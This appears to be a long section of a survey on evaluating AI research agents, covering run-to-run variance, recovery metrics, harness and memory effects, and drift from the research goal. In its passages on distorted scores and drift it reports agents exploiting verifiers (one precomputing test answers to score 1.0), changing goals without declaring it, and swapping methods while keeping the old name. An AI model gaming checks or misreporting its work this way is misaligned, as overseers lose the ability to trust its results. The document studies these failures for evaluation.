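AutoLab (Xu et al., June 2026) has some of the broadest data on repeated runs of research-like work. Fifteen of its tasks involve speeding up system software, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve training or serving models, and four involve GPU code. The agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve the baseline program. Seventeen models attempted every task three times in the same harness.

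Tasks with bounded quality measures use the linear score described earlier. For speed, with $m$ as the running time, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_{\text{base}}/m)}{\log(m_{\text{base}}/m_{\text{ref}})}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In one task, the baseline takes 750 milliseconds and the expert's program 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds, which earns about 0.93. On this task, halving the running time always adds 0.17. On another, where the expert's program is 10,000 times faster than the baseline, it adds only 0.04. The same variation in running time therefore produces very different SDs, and it is risky to compare SDs between tasks.

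For each model, Xu and colleagues computed the SD of the three scores on each task, then averaged the SDs across tasks. They did the same for the range, which is the difference between the best and worst scores. The results below cover six of the 11 models in their main comparison.

| Model | avg@3 | best@3 | Mean SD | Mean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.099 | 0.180 |
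| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.114 | 0.209 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.189 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.154 | 0.281 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.189 | 0.344 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.127 | 0.226 |

The strongest model was also the steadiest, but Grok 4.20 scored lower than Kimi K2.6 despite being steadier. Gemini and Kimi look equal on best@3, but Gemini is 0.05 ahead on avg@3. Across all 11 models, the gap between best@3 and avg@3 tended to widen as the mean SD rose (a correlation of 0.84), so ranking by best@3 alone overrates erratic models.

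The exact values call for some caution because the averages in this analysis are higher than those in the main results (0.77 versus 0.68 for Opus 4.6), and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper also says that Opus 4.6 has less than half the dispersion of the other top-five models, but the figure for Gemini contradicts this.

With a typical standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of an average over 36 tasks and three runs is about 0.015. Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini in the main results (0.68 to 0.50) is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the next three models, at 0.46, 0.45 and 0.43, could well change if the evaluation were repeated.

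#### Runs that scored zero

About a quarter of the 11 main models' runs, 302 in total, scored zero. Xu and colleagues read all of these and sorted them into four groups: runs that used up their time or context without submitting anything, submissions that were wrong or no better than the baseline, submissions that broke the rules, and technical faults unrelated to the agent. Many failures came from poor use of time. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to spend too long reasoning about each action, and in 9 of its 12 runs on graphics code it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out.

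Such failures can account for most of the measured instability. On one task, Kimi K2.6 had a best score of 0.99 and an average of 0.66, which is what two nearly perfect runs and one zero would give. An SD alone can't show whether the agent's ideas varied in quality or whether it failed to submit in time.

#### Does persistence predict success?

Xu and colleagues conclude that how persistently an agent tests and revises its work predicts its final score better than the quality of its first attempt. Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per run, while Gemini took 12. In the task with the 18-millisecond result, Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changes and measurements in about 40 minutes. Across models, the average score rose with both the number of steps and the running time.

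The paper gives no correlation coefficient for either predictor, though. A comparison between models also can't separate persistence from ability, because an agent that keeps finding improvements has more reason to continue. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make a better comparison, between repeated runs of the same harness and model. Runs that used more computing time still scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The two researchers note that this doesn't prove causation either, since a search that is going well may last longer.

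### ResearchGym: rare peaks

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set tasks closer to original research in *ResearchGym*. They took five award-winning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines with a method of their own. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs.

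That run's task was to explain the predictions of time-series models. It outperformed the original paper's method on one measure, scoring 0.589 against 0.463, but on the second it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. It counts as a success because the benchmark averages the two measures. A best@3 score can therefore depend on a single run and on how the benchmark combines its measures.

An agent's best run can be far from its typical one. On a reinforcement-learning task, the best of three runs had a return of 1,407, but the average was 580, so the other two must have averaged about 166. The baseline was 3,395. Garikaparthi and colleagues also report scores as a share of the original method's result, which can make weak runs look strong. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the best run reached over 90% of that result, but it was still worse than the baseline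 supplied to the agent and would score 0 under AutoLab's formula.

The team then resumed the best run of each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, because the agent spent most of the time on retries. Persistence therefore seems to help only while the agent is still learning from its tests.

### General measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) offers the broadest framework. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means that the agent behaves similarly under identical conditions, and robustness means that it performs steadily when conditions change. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches its success, and safety means that its failures do limited harm. Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions,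 and the consistency metrics apply directly to repeated runs.

Outcome consistency for a task with pass rate $\hat{p}$ is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. It is 1 if all runs pass or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The example's pass rate of 2/3 gives 1/9. The value also depends on the number of runs. An agent that passes at random half the time would have an average consistency of 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, so only studies with the same number of runs per task are comparable.

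Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs. The second counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, then divides that number by the length of the longer sequence. Resource consistency measures how much the use of money, time or tool calls varies between runs. It divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages these ratios and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

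Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

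Neither benchmark involves research, where some inconsistency may be welcome. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave out trajectory consistency for open-ended creative work. In ResearchGym, the agents arguably varied too little. On the task about learning without forgetting, more than 20 runs produced methods that had different names but followed the same approach. Consistent methods are useful for auditing an analysis, but repeated runs are of little use in a search for new ideas if they all try the same one.

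### Repeats with newer models

Results from the second half of 2026 range from erratic to almost perfectly repeatable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 models that each attempted 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of the tasks every time. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never solve one all 20 times, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, which makes them easier to anticipate.

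*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 short desktop tasks five times each and solved 42 every time, two some of the time and six never. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests code for physics simulations, three runs were enough to separate two systems. One produced sufficiently fast and correct code on 64% to 66% of tasks, and the other did so on 38% to 42%.

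*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analyses, is closer to research. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts on 54% of tasks, but in all three on only 31%. On a second group it never succeeded, so both figures were 0. The number of repeats needed therefore depends on the agent and the task, and the safest way to find it is to run a small pilot with the actual task.

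### What to hold fixed

A comparison between two agents should keep everything constant except the part under test. That includes the harness and its instructions, the tools, the budget of time and money, the hardware, and the model's version and reasoning setting. In AutoLab, Xu and colleagues reran four models on 25 tasks in other harnesses, and Kimi K2.6's average score went from 0.21 in one to 0.64 in another. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the four in the first harness, and Kimi did in the second. But the second harness also had a custom prompt that told the agent to keep optimising, and Kimi's cost per run was five times as high there, so the instructions and budget had changed along with the software.

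Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code and Codex, two commercial harnesses with different models. These had limits of 24 hours and $20, twice what the GPT-5 agent had at first, so a direct comparison with its scores is doubtful. Evaluators can't fully control test conditions for models reached over the internet, because a provider can change the software behind a model's name without notice. Alternating runs of the agents on the same days at least spreads such changes evenly among them.

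Researchers also need a common rule for failed runs. AutoLab gives 0 to a run that submits nothing. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats a run if it leaves no model to evaluate, and *RecurSciBench* excludes tasks without a valid run. An agent that often fails to submit would look much better under either of these two rules than under AutoLab's.

Even under fixed conditions, runs of the same agent soon diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks and found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then developed into different strategies. This happened even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

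Runs that take different routes can end at the same score, and the SD doesn't reflect the difference between them. Three of the ten rule-breaking runs in the flight-delay experiment scored no higher than the best legitimate run, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka identified them only by checking the code.

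## Measuring recovery after the score drops

The example run's score dropped twice. It fell from 0.60 to 0.45 at the fourth checkpoint and was back at 0.61 two checkpoints later. It fell again at the end, from 0.66 to 0.58, and the agent submitted the weaker version. The final score doesn't show either drop. A recovery metric uses the whole score curve to measure how much the agent regained, how quickly, and how much of its best result it kept.

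The most detailed metric of this kind comes from Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Meituan. They ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks from Xu and colleagues' AutoLab, for a total of 756 runs, all in the Claude Code harness. The study cost about $100,000 in model use, and the last runs ended on July 10, 2026. The researchers used fixed rules to compute three process scores from the verifier's results and the logged commands. No language model judged the runs, so anyone with the same logs should get the same numbers.

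### Three scores computed by rule

#### Solution Framing

Solution Framing measures how soon the agent finds a strong solution. Let $x_i$ be the verifier's score for checkpoint $i$. The running best is the highest score so far:

$$h_i = \max(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The formula uses exactly 20 checkpoints. A longer run loses everything after the twentieth, and a shorter one keeps its last running best for the remaining places. The score is the mean of an early, a middle and a late average:

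$$C_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=6}^{10} h_i + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=11}^{20} h_i\right)$$

In the example, the running best goes 0.40, 0.52, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.66 and then stays at 0.66. The three averages are 0.544, 0.650 and 0.660, so Solution Framing is 0.618. Neither drop affects Solution Framing, because a running best never falls.

#### Execution

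Execution measures how reliably the agent turns its ideas into working code. A checkpoint earns nothing if the program doesn't run, or if it gives wrong results on a task that tests for correctness. A working checkpoint earns 1, with a discount if the agent's attempts to build the program failed along the way:

$$C_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, d(n_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of checkpoints after the starting program, $g_i$ is 1 for a working version and 0 otherwise, and $n_i$ is the number of failed builds before checkpoint $i$. The factor $d$ is 1 with no failures, 0.85 after one, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more. Failures that the agent didn't cause, such as a missing compiler, don't count. The example log has no build records, but if all eight versions worked and one followed a single failed build, Execution would be 7.85/8, or 0.98.

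#### Feedback Control

Feedback Control combines two quantities. One is peak retention, which is the final score $f$ divided by the highest checkpoint score $p$. It counts as 1 if $f$ and $p$ are less than 0.01 apart. In the example, peak retention is 0.58/0.66, or 0.879.

The other quantity is recovery credit. A drop starts when a checkpoint scores more than 0.01 below the one before it, and an unbroken slide over several checkpoints counts as one drop. For drop $e$, let $p_e$ be the score just before it and $d_e$ the first score after it. The credit is

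$$q_e = \frac{1}{L_e}\cdot\frac{b_e - d_e}{p_e - d_e}\cdot D_e$$

where $b_e$ is the level the agent climbs back to and $L_e$ is the number of checkpoints it needs to get there. If the score returns to within 0.01 of $p_e$, the recovery is complete and $b_e = p_e$. If it never does, $b_e$ is the best score after the drop. An agent that makes no improvement gets no credit.

The factor $D_e$ accounts for trial and error between checkpoints. An agent can test several versions and commit only the one that worked, which would make its recovery look faster than it was. Each additional version lowers the factor on the same scale used for failed builds, and the result is averaged over the checkpoints in the recovery. If the agent tests only one version per checkpoint, $D_e$ is 1.

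For a run with $M$ drops, the final formula is

$$C_3 = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{f}{p} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M} q_e$$

and a run without any drops gets its peak retention alone. In the example, the agent recovers completely from the first drop in two checkpoints, for a credit of 0.5. It never recovers from the last one, so that credit is 0. The mean credit is 0.25, and Feedback Control is half of 0.879 plus half of 0.25, or 0.564.

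A run with only three checkpoints, at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.58, has the same final score as the example but a lower Solution Framing score, 0.553. Its Feedback Control is a perfect 1.00 because the score never fell and the agent never had to recover. We can't tell from this run what the agent would do after a setback.

### What the seven models did

The results below are averages over the 36 tasks. Recovery credit covers only runs with at least one drop.

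| Model | avg@3 | best@3 | Checkpoints per run | Drops per checkpoint | Recovery credit | Peak retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 11.6 | 8.4% | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 16.0 | 6.7% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 10.1 | 13.4% | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 2.5 | 6.9% | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 5.2 | 7.7% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
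| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 4.9 | 7.0% | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The strongest and weakest models are 0.237 apart on avg@3 but only 0.122 apart on best@3. Li and colleagues conclude that current models differ more in reliability than in the best work they can do. That seems right, although best@3 narrows the gap somewhat because it favours erratic models.

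GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the study's main example of similar results from different processes. Their average final scores differ by 0.011, and both score 0.555 on Solution Framing. GPT-5.5 scores higher on Execution (0.958 vs. 0.889), while Gemini scores higher on Feedback Control (0.920 vs. 0.858).

Gemini's Feedback Control is high because it rarely had anything to recover from, not because it handles setbacks better. Its recovery credit in the table is the lowest of all seven models, about half of GPT-5.5's. Gemini's first scored version already reached 84% of the run's eventual best on average, and the model usually stopped after one or two more versions. GPT-5.5 started at 45% and kept going, with more drops along the way. Their equal Solution Framing scores also don't reflect how differently the two models searched.

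LongCat-2.0, Meituan's own model, has the same problem. It ranked first on Feedback Control, at 0.928, but sixth on final score, Solution Framing, and recovery credit alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini and LongCat both score high on Feedback Control mainly because of peak retention and a lack of drops. The evidence for DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakness is stronger. The model kept only 80% of its best score, and its drops were the deepest, averaging 0.29.

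The models differ least in execution, where scores range from 0.880 to 0.967. Most of these agents can produce a program that runs, but their best solutions mostly combine known techniques. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify each model's best solution to each task, then checked every candidate for novelty by hand. Only three of the 252 solutions contained a new approach.

#### Differences between task types

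On GPU code, agents had trouble finding improvements and making them work. Solution Framing averaged 0.370 and Execution 0.850, both the lowest of any task type, but Feedback Control was 0.924. Tasks involving training or serving models had the highest Execution (0.985) and the lowest Feedback Control (0.743). Puzzles were easiest overall, with 0.737 for Solution Framing and about 0.93 for the other two scores.

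Li and colleagues take the 0.743 to mean that progress in model development is harder to stabilise. Noise could account for part of that figure. In one of these tasks, the agent trains a model to answer visual maths questions, and the verifier tests the model on 100 of them. One changed answer moves accuracy by 0.01 and the score by more, because the scoring divides by the gap between baseline and reference. Two training runs that differ only by luck could therefore count as a drop under the rules.

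The 0.924 for GPU code may also be too high. The formula gives a run a perfect Feedback Control score of 1.00 if all its checkpoints score 0, because it has no progress to lose. The researchers gave a 0 to two failed runs with a single checkpoint, but their written rules make no such exception for failed runs with more checkpoints.

### Effects of the harness and of memory

To test how the harness affects scores, Li and colleagues ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code each in Claude Code, in its developer's own harness (which for Opus is Claude Code), and in the open-source OpenCode. The ranking of the three models never changed, and no model's best@3 varied by more than 0.035. Average scores varied more. Compared with Claude Code, Kimi scored 0.055 higher in its native harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.019 and 0.014 higher. They conclude that the harness mainly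 affects stability. The evidence for Kimi is reasonable, but GPT-5.5's gains are about the size that chance would produce with three runs per task.

Scores on individual task types also shifted more than the small average differences suggest, in both directions. GPT-5.5's average on system tasks rose from 0.584 in Claude Code to 0.650 in Codex, its native harness, but its average on GPU code fell from 0.493 to 0.394. The GPU drop is uncertain because there are only four GPU tasks.

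This comparison covers only final scores, but another experiment is directly relevant to recovery. Claude Opus 4.8 studied LongCat's runs on three system tasks and rewrote the harness's instructions over four rounds. The revised instructions tell the agent to save each verified improvement, put risky changes in separate commits and restore its best version before finishing. LongCat's avg@3 rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on system tasks with the same harness. There was no clear gain on other types of task.

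The rule about restoring the best version would have raised the example run's Feedback Control score from 0.564 to 0.875. If the agent had restored the version from checkpoint 7 as a ninth checkpoint and submitted it, peak retention would have been 1 and the last drop would have earned full credit. One line of instructions can therefore make up for much poor judgement, so a Feedback Control score reflects both the model and the harness.

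The harness also affects how agents recover from crashes, which show up in Execution. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied AIDE, a harness that explores many variants of a program as branches of a tree. Lessons from one branch weren't available in the others, so the agent kept running into the same errors. The researchers added a shared list of known errors and fixes, along with rules for abandoning dead ends, without changing the model. Repeated encounters with known bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the share of versions that ran without an error rose from 54.7% to 79.0%.

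#### Erasing an agent's experience midway

An agent halfway through a run has a program and a memory of what it has tried. To find out how much the memory helps, Li and colleagues split runs near their midpoint. They let the agent continue as normal in one branch, and in the other they restarted it without its conversation, deleted its notes and stripped the comments from its code, leaving only the program. They compared the next commit from each branch on 32 tasks.

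For six of the seven models, the agent with its memory intact scored higher on average, with gains ranging from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat. Kimi's average was 0.013 lower with memory because a few of its agents committed unfinished versions that scored zero, but memory helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. The comparison stops at the first commit because an agent without memory can gradually relearn what it lost.

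Individual cases show that memory can help or hinder recovery. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had found that one method scored poorly and moved on, but after its memory was erased, it went straight back to that method. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek had tried the stronger algorithm once, measured it as slow and given up on it too early. The agent that remembered this result stayed with a weaker approach, while the agent without the memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the other.

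Lessons from one task can also carry over to another. Each model wrote notes on what it had learned from a successful run, then used them on 19 other tasks. DeepSeek, whose notes stressed checking constraints and undoing failed changes, gained 0.093 on avg@3, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 of 57 to none. Gemini's average, however, fell by 0.017.

### What can distort the scores

The most serious weakness of Feedback Control is probably that there can be few or no drops to recover from. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough estimate of the number of drops. GPT-5.5 had more than one per run, but Gemini had about one in every six runs. Gemini's low recovery credit may therefore be based on about 20 drops in 108 runs, and its high Feedback Control score is even weaker evidence about recovery. Li and colleagues warn about this problem and advise reading the score together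 with the number of checkpoints. It would be safer to report peak retention and recovery credit separately, along with the number of drops, and to leave the credit blank if there were none.

Weighting peak retention and recovery equally is also a convention. Weights of three quarters and one quarter would raise the example run's score from 0.564 to 0.722. Solution Framing also depends on where the count begins. In the study, the starting program takes the first of the 20 places, and adding a starting program with a score of 0 to the example would lower the result from 0.618 to 0.574. These choices matter little if every run follows the same rules, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret.

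More strangely, dividing by the number of checkpoints can give an agent less credit for a full recovery than for a partial one. Suppose an agent's score falls from 0.60 to 0.40, then rises to 0.58 at the next checkpoint. If it stops there, it has recovered 90% of the loss in one step and earns a credit of 0.9. If it continues and reaches 0.60 eight checkpoints later, it has recovered the whole loss in nine steps and earns only 0.11.

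The amount of work between checkpoints also varies, because the agent decides when to commit. Two checkpoints might be ten minutes apart or two hours. If the agent in the example had tested the version that scored 0.50 but not committed it, the first recovery would have taken one checkpoint instead of two. Even with the discount for the extra test, its credit would have risen from 0.5 to 0.85 for the same work. Recording the recovery time in hours as well would make this easier to spot.

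All three scores also depend on the verifier, so an agent that cheats it can appear to make excellent progress. Li and colleagues classed 16 of the 252 best solutions as exploiting the evaluation, eight of them by GPT-5.5. In one case, Opus worked out how the test program generated its supposedly random text pairs. It calculated all the answers during the warm-up phase, looked them up once the timing began, and scored 1.0. Process scores can be gamed in other ways too, so evaluators need to check the code behind the curve.

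#### When the agent scores itself

Many research tasks have no verifier, and the only scores in the log come from the agent's own tests. Correcting an error in those tests can then look like a failure. The example agent fixed an error in its evaluation script at 5:00. Suppose that error had let some training examples into the test set, and the score curve had come from this script. The fix would lower the score without any change to the classifier, and this would count as a drop under the rules. The agent might never get back to the inflated peak, which would also lower its retention. An agent that left the error alone would look better. Evaluators can avoid this by rescoring the earlier checkpoints with the corrected script before computing any metrics.

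Self-made scores can also be too noisy to show whether anything changed. In the run where an agent spent six rounds chasing a misleading score of 0.52, its quick test had a standard error of about 0.07, well above the apparent gain of 0.04. The full test had a standard error of 0.021. Until the agent fixed its script in the third round, the script also reused stored results from earlier versions, which made some rounds look better or worse than they were. The verifier's curve does not have these errors, but a return to the earlier score may still be luck if the agent never noticed the drop.

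### Newer models and human comparisons

Newer models have appeared since July 2026, but nobody seems to have published Feedback Control scores for them. The closest data on research tasks come from Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a company's benchmark from September 2026 with 29 tasks and 24-hour runs. Its main measure resembles Solution Framing but uses clock time:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} r_i\,\Delta t_i$$

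Here $r_i$ is the hidden-test score of the agent's best version over a period of length $\Delta t_i$, and $T$ is the length of the run. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. By hour 22, Fable was narrowly ahead on the time-averaged measure as well.

This curve can fall, unlike the running best in Solution Framing, because the agent sees only validation scores, and the version with the best validation score may do worse on the hidden test than the one before it. This happened to Fable 5.1 on a task about faster text generation. The agent couldn't see that drop, so what it did next would not show how it uses feedback. Bespoke Labs reports no recovery metric.

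*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) measures recovery for Claude Opus 5, although its tasks are unfamiliar games rather than research tasks. It checks whether the first attempt after a drop beats every earlier one. Six methods built on Opus 5 achieved this after 52 of 238 drops (21.8%), compared with 13 of 39 (33.3%) for the best human players. With so few human drops, the difference could be due to chance.

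*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents on work closer to research. It collects the code versions they saved while working on seven machine-learning competitions. The two agents, Codex and MLEvolve, both used GPT-5.4 mini for 12 hours. Codex edits a single working copy, while MLEvolve grows a tree of variants. A run has a setback when its score falls below its own best, and it recovers if the score climbs back.

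| Group | Setbacks recovered | Share of recoveries reaching a new best | Versions that return to an earlier approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 89.0% | 56.2% | 0.2% |
| MLEvolve | 41.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Top humans | 79.4% | 95.9% | 9.1% |
| Other humans | 72.1% | 95.2% | 7.2% |

Codex recovered more often than the top humans, but its recoveries led to a new best score much less often. To recover, people sometimes returned to an approach they had set aside, and 78.5% of the top humans' returns beat the version they went back to. Codex returned to an earlier approach once in 658 opportunities, and MLEvolve never did. Returning to an old idea and adjusting the current one can produce the same rise in score, so a score curve can't show which one happened.

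The gap between the two agents must come from something other than the model, but it may not mean that MLEvolve is bad at recovering. Yan and colleagues treat each path through its tree as a separate run. These paths average about five versions, compared with 32 for Codex, which leaves little time for recovery. A tree search can also respond to a setback by abandoning the branch and continuing on another, which this count would record as a failure. The Codex figure is also limited, since it comes from at most 18 runs.

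### Recovery in agents that operate a phone

Recovery is easier to define when evaluators know which steps lead to the goal. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) introduces GraceBench, a test of agents that operate phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. The researchers mapped the screens of ten apps and the actions that lead from one to another. For each of 169 tasks, they marked the part of the map that contains valid routes to the goal. An agent deviates when it leaves that part and recovers when it returns.

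Three measures describe recovery. The recovery success rate is the share of deviations from which the agent recovers. Average recovery latency is the average number of steps a successful recovery takes. Recovery ability is the average score over all deviations, where a successful recovery scores 1 divided by its latency and a failed one scores 0. A run without deviations is marked "not applicable", so an untested agent does not get the perfect score that Feedback Control would give it.

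Applied to the example run, with each score drop treated as a deviation, the different measures give quite different results:

| Measure | What it counts | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery credit (Li and colleagues) | Share of the loss regained, divided by checkpoints needed | 0.25 |
| Setbacks recovered (Yan and colleagues) | Any later return to the earlier best | 1 of 2 |
| Immediate new best (*Learn2Play Bench*) | Next attempt beats all earlier ones | 0 of 1 |
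| Recovery success rate (Zhang and colleagues) | Any return | 0.5 |
| Average recovery latency (Zhang and colleagues) | Steps per successful return | 2 |
| Recovery ability (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 divided by steps, or 0 if no return | 0.25 |

Recovery ability matches recovery credit here because the agent regained either all of the lost score or none of it, and tested one candidate per checkpoint. The latency of 2 excludes the last drop. An agent that recovers only from easy mistakes can have a low latency, so latency is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

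Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models with detailed and with brief instructions, in 3,718 runs of at most 15 actions each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks, 63.9%, but had the lowest recovery ability. With detailed instructions, it returned from 56% of its deviations, while Gemini 3.5 Flash returned from 81%, and faster, but completed only 33.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol deviated less often, and its mistakes may have been harder to undo, so these results don't prove that it is worse at recovering from the same mistake. Every measure based on naturally occurring setbacks has this problem, including recovery credit.

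The recovery success rate ranked the models fairly consistently. When the researchers repeatedly split the tasks in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of about 0.8 for success rate but only 0.58 for latency. AI agents produced the labels, which agreed reasonably well with human judgements on a sample of 3,487 steps, with a kappa of 0.77 for recovery.

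Agents that returned quickly also did better. Among comparable runs, those that got back on a valid route within three decisions completed the task 25.9% of the time, against 12.8% for those that didn't. However, once Zhang and colleagues accounted for whether the agent returned at all, they found no clear link between a higher speed score and success. Phone tasks are much shorter than research runs, but this result is a reason to be careful with the division by $L_e$ in recovery credit, which also assumes that faster recovery is better. Even when the agent returned from every deviation off the mapped route, it completed the task in only 31% of 1,301 runs.

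## Measuring drift from the research goal and the return to it

An agent can drift from its research goal without its score falling. At 6:00 in the example run, the agent switched from studying label noise to speeding up training. Faster training does not necessarily change the accuracy that the verifier measures, so the drift may not appear in the score curve. To detect it, evaluators have to compare the agent's actions with its instructions.

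Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually moves away from its assigned research question without evidence that justifies the change. Good researchers change their questions in response to evidence, so a metric that counted every change as drift would favour agents that ignore their own results.

### Drift or a justified change of question

An evaluator can use the log to check whether the agent had evidence for the change before making it, and whether the agent declared the change where a reader of the plan or report would see it. Evidence means a result that bears on the question, such as a failed test of the hypothesis. A crashed job doesn't count, because it shows only that the work is difficult.

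| | Agent declared the change | Agent did not declare it |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence came first** | Justified change of question | Justified change, but a misleading report |
| **No evidence** | Open drift, which a supervisor can still stop | Hidden drift |

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a clear case of a justified change. A chain of AI agents took four machine-learning ideas from proposal towards a finished paper. One idea was to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. The detector failed its first test. The revision agent then changed the question from whether the method works to why it fails, and the system replaced its five hypotheses with seven new ones. The final paper reports that the detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, and its abstract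 still states the original hypothesis.

This change passes both checks, but not every new hypothesis can be tested fairly on the existing data. The first on the new list is that the detector will do worse than simple baselines on the benchmark where it had just failed. An agent needs fresh data to answer a new question, even if it had a good reason to change the old one.

Evidence for a change can also weaken after the change is made. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes SIBYL, a research system that stores its plans, results and reviews as files. In a project on the internal features of a language model, SIBYL found a positive correlation of 0.35, the opposite of what it had predicted, and rebuilt the paper around that finding. A better-controlled comparison then found no significant effect (p = 0.299). The change was still justified when SIBYL made it, and an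 evaluator should judge it by what the record contained at the time.

In the example run, no result in the log favours switching to a study of training speed, and the journal doesn't mention the switch until 7:30. The switch is therefore hidden drift for the first 90 minutes.

### Drift of method under pressure

An agent can also keep its research question but, when the work gets hard, replace the planned method with something simpler and more familiar. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and list it as a main cause of failure in all three of their unsuccessful projects.

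One of these projects was supposed to train a world model, which predicts how an uncertain environment responds to actions, together with a planner, which searches a tree of possible futures. The training loop completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the cloud platform's time limits cut it off. The coding agent, Claude Code, treated the long running time as an error. It dropped the tree search and switched to actor-critic training, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another rates them.

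The two checks give a mixed result here. The timeouts were evidence that the plan was too computationally demanding for the platform, but not that tree search was a bad idea. The agent announced a "new strategy" in its log but kept "Differentiable Tree Search" in the algorithm's name. A separate agent that evaluated the output called the name a misnomer and asked for the change to be documented. Without that review, readers could have mistaken the results for a test of tree search, so declaring a change only in the log is not enough.

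In another project, the coding agent had to fit a complex method into a single file. On both attempts it wrote a simplified version and described the code in a comment as a prototype or skeleton. In the third project, an error in rebuilding an existing system led to a series of simplifications. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below published results, and one line of code kept the study's new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was meant to train.

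Checking only the topic would miss method drift, since the first agent was still working on planning in world models when it gave up the tree search. These cases can't show how common method drift is, because there were only four projects and Trehan and Chopra identified the failures by observation without counting them.

### Drift after compaction

Compaction may also cause drift, because the summary that replaces the older conversation may distort the goal or leave it out. *Report2Alpha-Bench* counts such cases. Four models each tried, over seven rounds, to turn the ideas in seven brokerage reports into formulas for picking stocks. The runs took 1.6 to 7.9 hours.

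An annotator found drift after compaction in only one of the 28 runs. The model in that run was muse-spark-1.3, and the drift seems to have affected its research records rather than its goal. In a second muse-spark-1.3 run, a summary mixed up some data fields, but the model later corrected the mistake, and the annotator did not count it as drift. The harness compacted gpt-6.1-sol's conversations 28 times without any drift.

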